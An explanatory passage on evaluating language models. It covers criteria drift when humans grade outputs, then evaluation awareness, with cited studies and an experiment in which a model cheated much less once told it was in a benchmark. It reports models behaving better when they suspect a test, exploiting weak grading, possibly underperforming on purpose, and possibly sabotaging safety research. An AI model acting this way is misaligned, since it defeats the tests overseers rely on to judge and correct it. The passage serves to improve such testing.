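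In an email from Ribeiro and Lundberg's essay, Marco apologizes that Scott will have to do a demo without him, because Marco is going rock climbing with the children tomorrow. The assistant's shorter version says that Marco can't do the demo tomorrow because he is going rock climbing with the kids. ChatGPT judged that the meaning was the same, and Ribeiro and Lundberg agreed. But the short version no longer makes clear that the demo will go ahead and that Scott has to give it alone. A tester who notices this may decide that "important information" includes what the reader is supposed to do, and would then have to recheck the emails already graded.

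Such changes limit how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose a tester grades 100 outputs and tightens a criterion after the first 40, and the new rule would reverse 4 of those 40 grades. A judge that applied the new rule perfectly would agree with the tester only 96% of the time. If failures are rare, those 4 outputs could be a large share of the failures.

A study of nine people using one tool shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Other observations are consistent with drift, such as the "Not Sure" cases in the AdaTest++ study and Ribeiro and Lundberg's report that writing tests often makes developers realize their definitions are wrong or vague. A more convincing study would have people grade the same outputs at the start and at the end, then count how many grades changed. A team can easily do this with its own grades before using them to evaluate a judge.

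### Tests that the target model recognizes

Unlike an older sentiment classifier, a current language model may be able to tell whether an input comes from a tester or a real user. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied this in Llama 3.3 70B using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, and they correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

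Whether a model knows it is being tested doesn't matter much when the test measures what the model can do. Knowing won't help a model work out who "he" refers to, although a model could still do badly on purpose. This knowledge matters more when the test measures what a model chooses to do, such as whether it takes a forbidden shortcut. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass such a test and then behave differently in use.

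Recent models often consider that they might be in an evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scored whether the model being tested treated the situation as a test and let that influence an important choice. This happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The measure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result,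 or by how much, and cheema argues that Anthropic should have estimated this.

A model can recognize a test without saying so, so reading its output isn't enough to tell whether it has. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions.

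A small experiment suggests how large the effect on behavior can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Runs in which the model took the shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
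| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, because it comes from one task and a few days' work. But it is consistent with how Fable 5.2 behaved elsewhere. The model cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, on a set of tasks with built-in temptations, but it exploited unintended flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Overall, peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and holds back mainly when the trap is easy to recognize.

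Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model can recognize the test. Suppose, using Fable 5.2's numbers, that a model takes the shortcut in 34% of runs when it sees no sign of a test. Its chance of completing 20 runs without taking the shortcut is $0.66^{20}$, or about 1 in 4,000, so 20 clean runs would be strong evidence that a model doesn't take it that often. If the model recognizes the test and its rate drops to 7%, the chance is $0.93^{20}$, or 23%, so 20 clean runs are weak evidence. A failure is just as informative as before, because a model that cheats even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more careful when it doesn't.

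AISI also tested two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

The experiment with the added line is an invariance test, since a sentence announcing a benchmark should not change how a model behaves. Testers can add such a sentence to almost any test. If the model's behavior changes a lot, as Fable 5.2's did, its clean results on recognizable tests are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A small difference is harder to interpret. The model may behave the same everywhere, or it may have recognized the test even without the added line, in which case both versions would show its best behavior.
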